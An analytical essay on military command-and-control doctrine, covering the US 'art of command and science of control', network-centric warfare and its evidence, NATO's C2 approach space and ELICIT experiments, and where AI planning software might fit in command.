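The Canadian Army acknowledges drawing extensively on Pigeau and McCann, and its 2018 manual adopts their balanced command envelope, including the warnings about ineffective and dangerous commanders. But the manual keeps NATO's definition of command as authority and adds that commanders exercise this authority through "the creative expression of the human will". In this version, commanders use creativity to exercise authority they have already been granted, so a soldier without authority no longer commands merely by being inventive.

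The manual also states that control increases agility, whereas Pigeau and McCann had warned that it restricts flexibility. The two claims are partly compatible, because a practised drill lets a unit react faster to situations it expects. Pigeau and McCann accept that standard procedures speed up a response, and their warning concerns situations that the procedures do not fit.

Armies have a practical reason to keep authority in the definition of command. A sergeant needs to know whose orders to obey, and he cannot work that out from a definition of command as "the creative expression of human will."

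## The art of command and the science of control in US doctrine

The U.S. Army also defines command as lawful authority, but for more than twenty years its manuals have added that command is an art and control is a science. The Army did not develop this contrast to justify automation, and in 2011 it replaced the phrase "command and control" in its main operations manual, partly to shift attention from technology to people. The contrast still seems to favour machine control, because people tend to expect computers to be good at science and bad at art.

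### From 2003 to 2019

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (FM 6-0, 2003) had separate sections on the art of command and the science of control, and another on combining them. The Army still called the whole activity "command and control". Its preferred way of doing it was mission command, in which superiors set the purpose and subordinates choose the method.

In February 2011 the U.S. Army changed *Operations* (2008), the manual from which its other doctrine follows. The Army sorts what a force does into "warfighting functions", such as intelligence and protection, and the change replaced command and control with mission command on that list. After nine years of war, the Army had decided that its traditional framework relied too much on the assumptions that complex problems needed technological solutions, that higher headquarters understood the situation better than lower ones, and that smaller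 forces would know enough about the enemy to strike precisely. The Army also thought the framework had neglected the commander. Roosevelt wrote in a trade-press report, *Army Doctrine Change Reflects Commander-Centric Operations*, that the change "puts the human in charge, not technology".

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) defined the art of command as "the creative and skillful exercise of authority through timely decisionmaking and leadership". It defined the science of control as the systems and procedures that improve the commander's understanding and help accomplish missions. The two definitions are not really parallel, since one describes something a person does and the other describes tools. The Army defined control itself separately, as the regulation of forces and warfighting functions in line with the commander's intent.

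By then "mission command" meant a philosophy of command, a warfighting function, and a system of people, networks, computers, procedures and equipment. Its formal definition began almost exactly like the joint definition of command and control, with the exercise of authority and direction by the commander, and then added mission orders and the initiative of subordinates. The Army was therefore naming the activity of command after one style of commanding. It also used the term for its information systems, although the term was meant to put people above technology.

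The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) brought back "command and control" as the name for the activity and kept "mission command" for the Army's approach to it. The Army conceded that using "mission command" for both had caused "unforeseen ambiguity", and that different generations of leaders expected different things from the term. The other American services and the allies had also kept using the older phrase. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), the Army's announcement, adds that the change matched the vocabulary of its network modernisation plan.

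The 2019 edition still appears to be in force. The Army has since revised FM 6-0 as well, but according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, that manual now covers only the command and control system, meaning people, processes, the network and command posts.

### The 2019 scheme

In 2019 the Army stopped formally defining "art of command" and "science of control", although its doctrine still uses both phrases. It also rearranged the topics under each heading.

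| | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Authority, decision making, leadership | Authority, responsibility, decision making, leadership |
| Control | Information, communication, structure, degree of control | Direction, feedback, information, communication |

In 2019, U.S. Army doctrine made responsibility a separate element of command, where earlier doctrine had covered it under authority. The Army calls command personal because "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Decision making means choosing a course of action and adjusting it later, and leadership means getting people to carry it out.

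The four elements of control form a circuit. Direction goes out, usually as plans and orders, and feedback comes back, showing where events have departed from the plan. Information passes in both directions, and communication is the means of passing it and making sure people understand it. The Army reduces control to asking how the actual situation compares with the desired end state, and whether the plan needs adjusting to bring them together. The first question involves the same comparison a thermostat makes between a goal and a measurement.

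The most revealing change is in how the Army classifies the degree of control, or how tightly a commander holds subordinates. In 2012 the Army listed it as part of the science of control, while also naming it among the matters that call for a commander's judgement. In 2019 it placed the choice within the art of command. One of its examples is the German advance through the Ardennes forest in May 1940. Large armoured columns had to share a few difficult roads, so they relied on complex timetables. Some subordinate commanders ignored their assigned routes, and on the second day General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty. Once the same troops were fighting along the river Meuse, the German army expected its officers to act on their own initiative. A good staff officer could have calculated the timetable, but Kleist had to use his judgement to decide how far to trust his officers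 at the river.

### Why control is "more science than art"

The Army calls control "more science than art" because it relies on objectivity, empirical methods and analysis. Staffs can measure how fast units move, how much fuel they burn and how far their weapons reach. Suppose our colonel's supply column has 60 trucks, spaced 50 metres apart and crossing the bridge at 15 kilometres an hour. The column is about three kilometres long and needs about twelve minutes to pass a given point. Any two competent staff officers should get the same answer, though they might disagree about whether the bridge is worth the casualties.

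The Army's constraints on a unit include movement rates and weapons effects, but also rules of engagement and legal and ethical considerations, which a staff cannot measure as it measures fuel. For example, whether a colonel may lawfully shell a farmhouse beside a bridge depends on who is inside, what they are doing, and how much harm to civilians would be excessive.

The Army also qualifies the formula. Applying control properly takes "some level of art", because commanders have to judge what their subordinates can do and allow for friction, Clausewitz's word for the small difficulties that add up and make simple things hard in war. The twelve minutes are enough only if no truck breaks down and no driver takes a wrong turn. An experienced officer might allow half an hour, and would allow longer for a unit that had not slept.

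The Army illustrates control with the battle of Austerlitz on 2 December 1805. Napoleon had deliberately shown the Russians and Austrians a weak right flank, and as they moved to attack it, they exposed the high ground in their centre. At 8.45 in the morning, Napoleon asked Marshal Soult how long his two hidden divisions would need to reach the top. Soult said less than twenty minutes, and Napoleon decided to wait another quarter of an hour. He gave the order at 9.00, and Soult had taken the heights by 9.30. Soult's estimate is the kind of information that the science of control supplies. Although the Army prints the story in its chapter on control, Napoleon's decision to wait rested on his judgement of how far the enemy would commit himself.

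### The Marine Corps and Air Force versions

The US Army borrowed some of its thinking on control from the Marine Corps, or at least shares it. Both services call command and control the most important single activity in war or operations, in nearly the same words; the Marine Corps manual does so at the start of its first chapter, *The Nature of Command and Control*. Like the Marines, the Army wants feedback, which it expects from subordinates, superiors, neighbouring units and outside the chain of command.

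The U.S. Marine Corps and the Army classify the direction of troops differently. The Marine Corps treats control as the feedback that reaches the commander, so directing troops is part of command. The Army treats direction as an element of control. Machine control in the Marine sense would be a modest proposal, in which a machine would gather and sort reports and show the commander where the plan was failing. It would be more ambitious in the Army's sense, because the machine would also assign tasks and tell units how to work together.

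The U.S. Air Force divides command and control differently. For decades it summed up its approach as centralised control and decentralised execution. Its 2021 basic doctrine changed this to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One air commander keeps authority over the whole air campaign. Several headquarters share the planning and coordination, so the campaign can continue if an enemy missile destroys one of them or cuts its communications. Crews decide how to carry out their missions as conditions change.

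Under this formula, control is work that can move from place to place while command stays put, and much of the planning counts as control. On both points, the formula fits the CSBA proposal better than the Army's scheme does. But the Air Force was thinking of moving work between groups of officers. Each new location would still have someone with delegated authority who answered to the air commander, and the formula doesn't cover moving the work to software.

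### From science to software

The Army describes control as depending on things that staffs can measure. One could argue that computers should therefore handle control, because they process measurements faster and with fewer errors than staffs do.

The manuals support much of this. The U.S. Army accepts that people can reduce many aspects of an operation to "numbers, calculations, and tables", and it wants networks to relieve staffs of routine data. Commanders may let staff officers and subordinate leaders set most control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, so commanders need not do this work themselves. In 2012 the U.S. Army distinguished positive control, in which commanders and subordinate leaders actively coordinate, from procedural control, in which units follow standing instructions without asking permission each time. The line at the bridge past which the infantry must not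 fire is a procedural control. Software could plausibly draw such a line, send it to every unit and warn anyone about to cross it.

The conclusion still does not follow from the word "science". In the manuals, the word means that control relies largely on measurement and analysis, and a subject can rely on both without having a fixed procedure for reaching the right answer. Calling something an art does not mean that machines cannot do it, either. Chess players long thought of judging a position as an art, and programs now do it better than any person. Although the Army's contrast fairly describes two kinds of thinking, it is a poor guide to what software can do.

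It also fails to cover the work that CSBA would give to software. The U.S. Army lists allocating resources, which include units, among the matters that call for a commander's judgement. It adopts the joint definition of command, which covers planning and organising forces as well as controlling them. It also counts decision making as an element of command, and describes analytic decision making as generating several options, comparing them against criteria and selecting the best. Choosing the infantry company and the engineer platoon for the bridge was hard to classify in the abstract, but under the Army's scheme it is part of command, as is much of the rest of what the proposed software would do.

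This does not rule the software out, because staffs already do much of this work for their commanders. The Army sets a firmer limit by listing the control measures that a commander may not delegate: her intent, the unit's mission statement, her planning guidance, the information she most needs to make decisions, and the facts she most needs to hide from the enemy. The Army classes all of these as control, although writing the intent is among the most personal acts of command. A commander must therefore do some control work herself, and may delegate some of the work of command. This list is a better guide to what the Army would let a machine do than the formula about art and science.

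Another difficulty is that control depends on accurate information. The Army warns that the common operational picture, the shared display of where units are and what is happening, may be wrong because of late reports, mistakes, or enemy deception. It adds that a commander whose subordinates are afraid to report bad news will probably work from false assumptions. A faster computer does not help if the information is wrong, though software that checked reports against sensor data might catch some errors.

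In places the Army resists the idea of machine control more directly. It denies that war can be "precisely controlled by machines, calculations, or processes", and holds that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform". The first claim is an objection to expecting precision, and it applies as much to a human staff with a rigid timetable as to a computer. The Army gives little argument for the second, which resembles Pigeau and McCann's axiom.

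The Army is building software that would help with command as well as control. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment at Fort Irwin, California, with the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, which brings AI applications to every level of command. The test aimed for "decision speed at the operational level, at scale", and the 2019 manual treats decisions as part of command.

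A case from Vietnam shows how closely calculation and command can be linked. On 12 June 1966, near Dak To, what seemed to be a North Vietnamese battalion surrounded Captain William Carpenter's company and was close to overrunning it. The only aircraft available carried napalm. Carpenter knew that a strike at the usual safe distance would not stop the attack, so he had the aircraft aim at the smoke marking his own position. He reckoned that the napalm would splash forward and hit more of the enemy than of his own men. The strike broke the attack and saved the company. Software that enforced the standard safe distances would have blocked it. A more capable program might have calculated the splash and recommended the strike, but with an estimate of how many of Carpenter's soldiers would burn. The Army considers accepting that risk part of command, however good the estimate is.

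## Network-centric warfare and forces that coordinate themselves

The US Army and the Marine Corps disagree about which way control flows, but in both accounts it flows to or from a commander. In the late 1990s, a group of American officers and analysts proposed that well-informed units could do much of the coordinating among themselves, an idea they called network-centric warfare. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, presented it to a wide military readership in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine. Alberts, Garstka and Stein developed the argument in a 1999 book of the same name.

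Alberts and Garstka later condensed the theory into a chain of claims. A force with a good network shares more information. Sharing improves the information and gives units shared awareness, meaning they understand the situation the same way. Units with shared awareness can self-synchronize, or fit their actions together without waiting for orders, and the whole force then fights much better.

The founders expected much of the gain to come from speed. A force that depends on its headquarters repeatedly pauses while senior officers collect reports and plan the next move, but units that coordinate themselves can keep going. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, another statement of the theory, presents this as more a matter of "human and organisational behaviour" than of technology.

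### How units would coordinate without orders

Suppose the colonel attacking the bridge has a network that shows every unit's position on a shared map. The evening before, she explains that she wants the bridge intact so that the supply column can cross by morning. She also sets some rules. The mortars open fire only when the infantry start to move, and any unit that takes on an extra job must post it on the map.

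At 4.20 one of the engineers' trucks breaks down two kilometres short of the river. The infantry captain sees its marker stop. He knows that the guards may blow up the bridge if he attacks before the engineers can reach the explosives, so he waits, although his orders are to attack at 4.30. The mortar crews see that he has not moved and hold their fire. A transport section posts that it will collect the engineers, and a second section, which had set off to do the same, turns back. The attack starts twenty minutes late, without the order to delay that someone would have had to give with an ordinary staff.

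Common intent, common rules and a common picture each prevent a different failure. Without common intent, the captain might have attacked on time because he had been ordered to. Without common rules, both transport sections might have gone, or neither. Without a common picture, the captain would not have known about the truck.

Alberts and Hayes (2003), in *Power to the Edge*, add competence and trust to the requirements. The captain has to judge correctly that waiting is safer than attacking, and he has to believe both the map and the transport section's promise. They do not assume that a force should try to coordinate itself without these conditions. They describe six approaches to command and control that worked in the twentieth century, from the Soviet army's detailed orders, issued on a fixed schedule, to the near autonomy of German corps commanders early in the Second World War. A networked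 force could use any of them. Alberts and Hayes would keep central orders for troops who lack the skill to act independently, for crises in which a misstep could start a war, and for weapons of mass destruction.

Their historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. The French and Spanish ships were heavier and carried more guns, but the British had better crews and could fire faster. Admiral Nelson therefore planned to sail straight at the enemy line and break it, turning the battle into a series of close fights between ships. He discussed the plan with his captains in the weeks before the battle. They could hardly communicate once the fighting began, but several times a captain saw another British ship fighting a larger enemy ship and attacked the enemy from the other side. The British lost no ships, and their opponents lost about 20.

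Trafalgar is a good example of self-synchronization, but it is weak evidence for networks because Nelson's captains got their common picture by looking around them and their common intent from long conversations. The battle supports Builder and colleagues' case for a well-understood command concept at least as strongly as it supports the case for networks.

### Control without a controller

A police officer at a crossroads controls traffic by watching the cars and signalling to the drivers. Traffic at a roundabout is about as orderly with nobody in charge, because drivers can see one another and know who has to give way. The roundabout's designer influences how all of them drive without directing any of them.

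Alberts and Hayes want military control to work more like the roundabout. They define its aim as keeping a situation within acceptable bounds, and they doubt that a headquarters can do this by comparing events with a plan and intervening when they diverge. That method works only if the plan stays valid long enough for the headquarters to send it out, see whether it is working and revise it, which they think is increasingly difficult or impossible. In their view, nobody can impose control on many independent actors, and it has to emerge from the conditions in which those actors make their choices.

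Command then consists mainly of creating those conditions. It includes choosing goals and priorities, allocating resources, setting limits, and changing any of these when necessary. Alberts and Hayes think several people can share this work. They write of "command intent" instead of the commander's intent, and point out that large operations often have no single person in charge. In Somalia in the 1990s, for example, the American task force commander did not command certain special forces.

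This alters the classical distinction considerably, since regulation at the bridge now comes from the network and its users instead of the colonel's staff. The colonel does less once the attack begins, but she has to think harder beforehand, because a badly chosen rule will misdirect everyone who follows it.

Alberts and Hayes cite Pigeau and McCann in support of spreading command widely, but the two pairs classify the captain's decision to wait differently. Pigeau and McCann would call it command because no plan provided for the delay, while Alberts and Hayes would treat it as part of the behaviour from which control emerges. Whether self-synchronization reduces command or gives more of it to junior officers therefore depends partly on how command is defined.

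Critics worried that nobody would be accountable. Alberts and Hayes reply that blame should be easier to assign, because everyone will know more about the situation, the intent and the rules. Their reply is only partly convincing. A record of what the captain could see on his map would help an inquiry. But if the guards blew up the bridge while he waited, the fault might lie in rules that several people had written together.

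### Fighters with and without a data link

The best-known numbers supporting the theory come from air combat. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows other aircraft's positions on a cockpit screen. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties, in engagements ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. The capability of the opposing aircraft stayed the same throughout.

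| Simulated enemy losses for each friendly loss | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 multiplied the ratio by about 2.6 in both conditions. In *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), RAND researchers Daniel Gonzales, John Hollywood and colleagues tried to explain why. They modelled the opening of a fight between four F-15s, supported by an AWACS radar aircraft, and four enemy fighters. Over voice radio, a controller could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds. Describing all nine aircraft in the model would therefore take about 30 seconds, during which a jet flying at 300 metres a second travels nine kilometres. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry the position of one aircraft.

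RAND gave a position full marks if it was less than a second old, a quarter of the marks if it was between one and ten seconds old, and normally none if it was older. It averaged this with other measures, such as whether a pilot could tell friend from enemy, and scored the pilots' awareness at 0.45 with voice alone and 0.91 with Link 16.

Pilots told the researchers that the extra awareness let them spend less time building a mental picture, so they could fight more engagements before running low on fuel. Wingmen, who usually flew defensive patrols, could attack as well. Pilots could also approach from a better angle before their own radars had found the enemy. In one ambush, an F-15 chased an enemy towards other F-15s that had switched off their radars but still appeared on its screen. RAND counts the ambush as tactical self-synchronization.

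The kill ratios are good evidence that the data link helped, but the evidence that it helped through self-synchronization is much weaker. RAND had no data on the decisions pilots made in the exercises. It held formal interviews with two pilots and discussed its findings with four others, then scored decisions at 0.2 and 1.0 according to whether each group would have known enough to use the four tactics. Pilots might have won more fights because they saw the enemy sooner, without coordinating any better. RAND calls the analysis "not fully conclusive" in its introduction, but says in its final chapter that the case study validated the theory's overall conclusions. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski then directed, sponsored the project, and Garstka monitored it.

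AWACS aircraft controlled and cued the F-15s in every engagement of the exercises, with or without Link 16. The exercises therefore compared two ways of informing pilots under central direction, and did not test how pilots would perform without that direction.

The pilots in the trials flew the same type of aircraft, had similar training, and agreed on their goal. Larger operations involve problems the trials could not capture. An army division has to move fuel, share roads, protect civilians, and choose between objectives that its units may rank differently. RAND calls the scenario relatively simple, doubts whether its method would work for something as complicated as command intent, and recommends studying ground manoeuvre and stability operations.

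### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003 was a larger but uncontrolled trial. The U.S. Army War College described it as the first use of information-age theory in war, and as an impressive success in speed and lethality. Nextgov's *Network-centric warfare* (2003) reports that Vice President Dick Cheney credited advances in command and control with faster decisions and more precise strikes. It also quotes Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who said of network-centric warfare that he and many others with Pentagon experience still "have no clue what it is".

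The network worked best far from the fighting. MIT Technology Review reported that headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had impressive digital connections, while some units in the desert outran their high-bandwidth relays, waited hours for downloads and saw their software lock up. The Marines' own review concluded that the 1st Marine Division "found the enemy by running into them".

Troops had a better picture of their own side. The 4th Infantry Division already tracked friendly vehicles with a system that relied on line-of-sight radios. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Army lacked the money and time to install those radios in the 3rd Infantry Division, so it turned to a satellite version called Blue Force Tracking. The 3rd Infantry Division's after-action report, which StrategyPage reproduces, lists the underlying software among the tools that gave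 better results. But in the same report, the division asked for much of what self-synchronization requires: a single system for all the services, a "true common operating picture", and long-range communications that work on the move.

West (2004), in *Maneuver Warfare*, credits the Marines' success to mission-type orders, the kind that mission command relies on. He thinks better networks would have played a minor part in three of the campaign's critical decisions: whether to halt in the desert, whether to charge 110 kilometres to Baghdad, and whether to raid the city or seize it. His view counts against the more ambitious claims for network-centric warfare, but less against self-synchronization, which is meant to help units coordinate their movements after someone has made such decisions.

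Even the successes are hard to interpret, because the Iraqi forces were weak. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* concludes that the concept works, but concedes that the Americans tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq against "markedly inferior" opponents.

Other critics thought the founders had promised too much from the start. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objects that Cebrowski and Garstka predicted total dominance for the side with the better network and supported this with studies of companies. The comparison is weak because companies, unlike armies, do not normally attack their rivals' communications and supplies. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* attributes the theory's appeal to its promise to remove the fog of war, and says the theory influenced which weapons the Pentagon bought.

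A common picture can also spread an error to everyone at once. If the map had wrongly shown the engineers at the bridge, the infantry and the mortars would have coordinated their actions around the same mistake.

### Did network-centric warfare centralise decisions?

Clark and colleagues present their proposal as a break with network-centric warfare, which they say focused on "improving U.S. military decision-making by centralizing it". They say it relies on commanders who can see a whole theatre of war and talk to all their forces there. They cite the 1998 article by Cebrowski and Garstka, even though that article argued for organising complex operations from the bottom up. Alberts and Hayes went further, proposing to move power to the "edge" of the organisation, where people deal directly with events.

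The complaint about communications is fairer. The claims all depend on a robust network, and in the foreword to *Power to the Edge* John Stenbit, the Pentagon official responsible for building one, predicted that technology would "eliminate the constraint of bandwidth" within a decade. An enemy able to jam radios and attack satellites can disable that network. Units might still synchronize themselves for a while by relying on intent and training, as they did at Trafalgar, but they would lose the shared map.

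Clark and colleagues' claim is better supported if it refers to how armed forces used their networks. A network that shows a captain the whole battle also lets a general monitor the captain. Alberts and Hayes admit that it would allow a force to centralise command and control almost completely, and they rely on commanders not to use it that way. Van Creveld's history gives little reason to expect such restraint. People can have information without the right to act on it, and NATO's later model of C2 treats the two as separate axes.

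The founders of network-centric warfare and the CSBA researchers both want dispersed units that can act quickly without waiting for a distant headquarters, but they disagree about who should coordinate them. In *Power to the Edge*, software agents find and filter information, and people decide what to do with it. Clark and colleagues doubt that junior officers without a planning staff would decide well, and fear they would fall back on habits an enemy could predict. The researchers would leave much of the coordination to software and have each commander direct only the forces within reach of her communications, an arrangement they call context-centric C3. At the bridge, a program could recommend that the infantry captain wait and the colonel could order him to, so the captain would no longer have to work that out for himself.

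## NATO's model of how decision rights are shared

A decision right is an entitlement to make a particular kind of decision. The infantry captain at the bridge used one when he decided to wait for the engineers. Alberts and Hayes treated decision rights and access to information as things an organisation can vary independently.

Their scheme is called the C2 approach space, and three NATO research groups helped develop it. SAS-050 built a general reference model of command and control. SAS-065, formed in 2006 with Alberts as chair and Hayes as a member, applied the space to coalitions. SAS-085 then studied how organisations move from one way of working to another.

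### Three axes

The first axis is the allocation of decision rights. Within a single army, it runs from a commander who keeps nearly every decision to a force in which almost anyone may make decisions. The second is the pattern of interaction, which runs from a few fixed channels to unrestricted contact. The third is the distribution of information, or how much of the information needed for its tasks each participant has. The three axes form a cube, with tight central control near one corner and self-coordinating forces at the opposite corner.

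NATO's SAS-065 group focused mainly on operations where several organisations share a space and none is in charge of the rest. For these, it redefined the first axis as the extent to which participants give up decision rights to the collective. Suppose an allied brigade and a relief charity also need the colonel's bridge. Each could keep the right to send trucks across whenever it likes, or all three could let a joint office set the timetable. NATO counts the rights that participants actually exercise, which may differ from those in a written agreement.

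The axes are not independent, because decision rights influence who talks to whom, and both influence who learns what. In 2006 an American exercise called Strong Angel III simulated a deadly pandemic and a cyberattack, with more than 800 participants. They concentrated on communications and gave little thought to who would decide what. NATO's researchers rated the participants' information sharing one step above the bottom of the scale, and their effectiveness at the bottom.

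### Five ways of working together

SAS-065 marked out five regions of the cube.

| Approach | Decision rights given to the group | Contact between participants | Information shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | None | None | None |
| De-conflicted | Enough to set boundaries | Occasional | About the boundaries |
| Coordinated | Enough to link separate plans | Periodic | About the linked activities |
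| Collaborative | Enough to make one shared plan | Nearly continuous | Across all the joint work |
| Edge | No fixed allocation | Unlimited | Everything relevant |

Under a de-conflicted approach, the colonel, the brigade and the charity would have separate hours for crossing the bridge. Under a coordinated approach, the charity might time its ambulances to follow the brigade's engineers. Under a collaborative approach, the three would write a single plan and pool some of their trucks. Under an edge approach, they would regroup to suit each job as it came up.

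NATO's peacekeeping force in Kosovo had conflicted relations with aid organisations in its first year, 1999–2000. Hundreds of these organisations were active there, and nobody found an effective way to coordinate their work with that of the troops.

After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, the government chose de-confliction, keeping military and civilian helpers apart and separating national decisions from local ones. During search and rescue, the participants had no shared understanding of what had happened or what needed doing, so NATO rated the results as conflicted.

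The German response to the Elbe floods of 2002 was coordinated. It involved more than 25,000 volunteers, along with fire services, police, the army and a federal relief agency. German law and practice gave each official body a role, and the bodies could recognise when they had to work together. Charities had no set role, and NATO rated the links with them as conflicted.

NATO's own troops in Bosnia in 1996 worked collaboratively, helped by decades of common standards and training. Their relations with the United Nations and other civilian bodies were only de-conflicted, because the mission kept military and civilian tasks apart. Opponents of the peace agreement exploited this gap, especially because the troops refused to do police work.

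The closest example of an edge approach is a US Army brigade in Iraq that had wheeled Stryker vehicles and was more thoroughly networked than the Stryker brigade before it. NATO's researchers rated it as edge on all three axes but as collaborative in effectiveness. Stryker brigades also had better mobility and more intelligence equipment than ordinary light infantry, so C2 does not explain all of their advantage.

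The edge approach fits the first axis awkwardly. From conflicted to collaborative, participants give up more and more of their rights to the group. At the edge they keep their rights, much as they do in conflict, but they share an understanding and purpose. Although NATO acknowledges a "qualitative difference" here and leaves a gap in the diagram, the axis still has no single meaning.

The ratings also illustrate the model better than they test it. Members of SAS-065 assigned them after the event, using reports that others had written, mostly for other purposes, and revised the model as they worked through the cases.

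### Why "mature" does not mean decentralised

NATO defines C2 maturity by how many approaches a force can use. Level 1 has only conflicted C2, and Level 2 has only de-conflicted C2. Level 3 adds coordinated C2, Level 4 collaborative C2, and Level 5 edge C2. From Level 3 upwards, a force must also recognise which approach suits the situation and be able to switch to it. A force that could only decentralise would therefore not be fully mature.

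The right choice depends largely on whether people can divide the problem. If the colonel, the brigade and the charity can use the bridge at different hours without affecting one another, a timetable is enough, and constant meetings would waste their time. If the brigade's engineers must strengthen the bridge before the charity's heavy trucks can use it, the three need to link their plans. NATO recommends collaboration when a problem cannot be fully divided, and the edge approach when the problem is also fast-moving and uncertain.

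Forces need money, training and time to become more mature, so NATO advises them to acquire only as much maturity as their likely missions require. Coordination was enough for the Elbe floods, but it was not enough in the parts of the response to the much larger 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami that were organized in a similar way. In a set of British wargames, officers in a traditional hierarchy felt less stress and needed to communicate less than officers in flatter task groups. The task groups had better shared awareness and planned further ahead, but they needed more joint training and were less clear about who was responsible for jobs that did not clearly belong to one group. The games were too short to show which arrangement would have won the campaign.

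The later SAS-085 group records the same conclusion, that edge C2 is "sometimes not the best approach". Its final report, NATO's *C2 Agility*, defines agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015) divides C2 agility into the range of situations in which a given approach works and the ability to notice that another would be better and switch in time.

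Forces may find it easier to centralise command than to decentralise it. Keith Stewart (2006), a Canadian defence researcher, argues in *Mission command: Elasticity, equilibrium, culture, and intent* that a force used to decentralised command can centralise for a while, but a centralised force cannot suddenly decentralise. Decentralised units have built up trust and shared expectations, which they can rely on when orders stop arriving, and centralised units have less of both. Stewart supports this with theoretical scenarios, not trials, but it is plausible because a general can start issuing detailed orders at once, while trust takes time to build.

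Organisations may also change approach without choosing to. When Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf coast in 2005, communications and C2 arrangements collapsed, and responders who had been coordinating their work fell back to conflicted C2. They took nearly a week to mount an organised response.

Matching approaches to situations is harder. The cube describes the approaches, but commanders also need a comparable map of the situations they may face, which NATO calls the endeavour space. SAS-143, a later NATO group, called that space "just a fluffy cloud" in its slides because nobody had yet given it dimensions. Without dimensions, the advice to choose the approach that fits is sensible but hard to test, because researchers can explain any failure afterwards as a poor fit.

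### A puzzle for seventeen people

The most controlled evidence comes from ELICIT, a computer-based experiment in which 17 people try to work out who will carry out a terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. The software gives each person a few facts, such as that a certain group attacks only at night, but nobody gets enough to solve the puzzle alone. Participants can send facts to one another or post them on four websites.

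In the hierarchical version, four teams of four people each handle one question. Each team has a leader and a website that the other teams cannot see, and a coordinator can see all four sites. The edge version has no teams or leaders, and everyone can see every site and answer every question.

NATO's researchers analysed 26 trials, 13 of each kind, with 442 participants from Boston University and the US Naval Postgraduate School.

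| | Edge | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised participants with a correct answer | 59% | 14% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 person-minutes | 6.42 | 2.38 |
| Timeliness score, standard puzzle | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| Timeliness score, harder puzzle | 5.7% | 0.43% |

The timeliness score rewards groups for getting the answer early. It is the share of the four questions that a person has right at a given moment, averaged over all participants and the whole trial. If everyone in a group had no correct answers for the first three-quarters of the trial and all four for the rest, the group would score 25%. The harder puzzle hurt the hierarchies proportionally more, but that result was not statistically significant. A larger analysis of 37 trials, including some at military academies in Portugal and Singapore, also found that edge groups were more often right and solved the puzzle faster.

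The differences are large, but the design favours the edge groups. Their members could read four websites, while most people in the hierarchies could read only one. NATO concedes that this greater access was likely to spread information more widely, but notes that participants still had to use it. The percentages in the first row also have different bases, because everyone in an edge group could submit answers, while only the leaders and the coordinator could officially do so in a hierarchy.

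More seriously, participants could exchange only the facts themselves. A leader could not give orders, ask questions or summarise what the team knew, which are much of a leader's job. The task also ended once people solved the puzzle, so nobody had to move troops or share out scarce trucks. ELICIT therefore provides evidence that open access helps a group to find things out, but little evidence about control in the sense of regulating forces. It also did not test edge C2 as NATO defines it, because the researchers judged that their "edge" groups behaved more like coordinated or collaborative ones.

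### Focus and convergence

In 2007 Alberts proposed replacing the term "command and control" with "focus and convergence". Focus means establishing an operation's purpose and setting. Convergence is the process of participants adjusting their actions so that the results move towards that purpose. At the bridge, the colonel, the brigade and the charity might agree that food has to reach the far bank by morning (focus), then keep changing their loads and crossing times until it does (convergence).

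Neither function requires a single person in charge. A general could provide both by giving orders, or a group of equals could provide them by negotiating. Boyd had also wanted to replace the phrase "command and control", but his alternative, "appreciation and leadership", still described what a leader does, whereas Alberts named the results that any arrangement has to produce.

The new terms did not replace the old ones. SAS-065 mentioned them in a footnote and kept "C2" in the name of its model. The British defence concept note *If not C2 then what* (2024) proposed another replacement, the "Operations Coordination Approach", for operations that bring together armed forces, civilian agencies, companies and universities.

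Alberts's terms make it easier to describe software's role, because a program that reschedules trucks contributes to convergence even if no one would call it a commander. But they don't specify who is responsible for the result, a question the older terms raise despite their faults.

### Where planning software would fit

CSBA's proposal is hard to place in the cube. If the planning software counts only as equipment, each colonel keeps the important decision rights, and her force sits fairly close to the centralised corner. But NATO counts the rights that participants exercise in practice. With the same formal rights, a colonel who studies each plan and often changes it is choosing the units herself, while one who approves every plan within seconds is in effect letting the software choose them.

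The interaction axis has a similar problem. Suppose the infantry and the engineers each exchange data with the software all night but never speak to each other. If the software counts as a participant, contact is nearly continuous, but if it counts as equipment, there is almost none. A position on the information axis is also hard to determine, because the software may hold every unit's reports while the captain sees only his own task. The axes measure how widely people and organisations share rights, contacts and information, but they include no rule for counting a machine that connects them.

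A force using the proposal would also move around the cube as its communications changed. When jamming divided the force into cells, relations between the cells might drop from coordinated to de-conflicted or worse. Clark and colleagues plan for this, whereas the agencies that Katrina cut off from one another had not. But the force would change its approach because of the state of its radios, and the new approach might not suit the battle.

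Alberts helped extend the scheme to machines in a 2015 briefing with Conley for a Pentagon advisory board's study of autonomy. They describe automation as delegating selected decision rights to "agents" that work within set rules, and autonomy as delegating decision rights within the commander's intent. They apply this idea of autonomy to people, robots and software. A program can then have a place in the cube, based on its decision rights, the information it can access and its interactions with people and other machines. Alberts and Conley do not work out the position of any actual system.

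The definition of autonomy has also shifted. A 2017 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the American research institute that published the briefing, defines it as freedom to operate "without external control or influence". CSBA's software could count as autonomous under the 2015 definition if it interpreted a commander's purpose. It would hardly qualify under the 2017 definition, because the commander sets its tasks and approves its plans.

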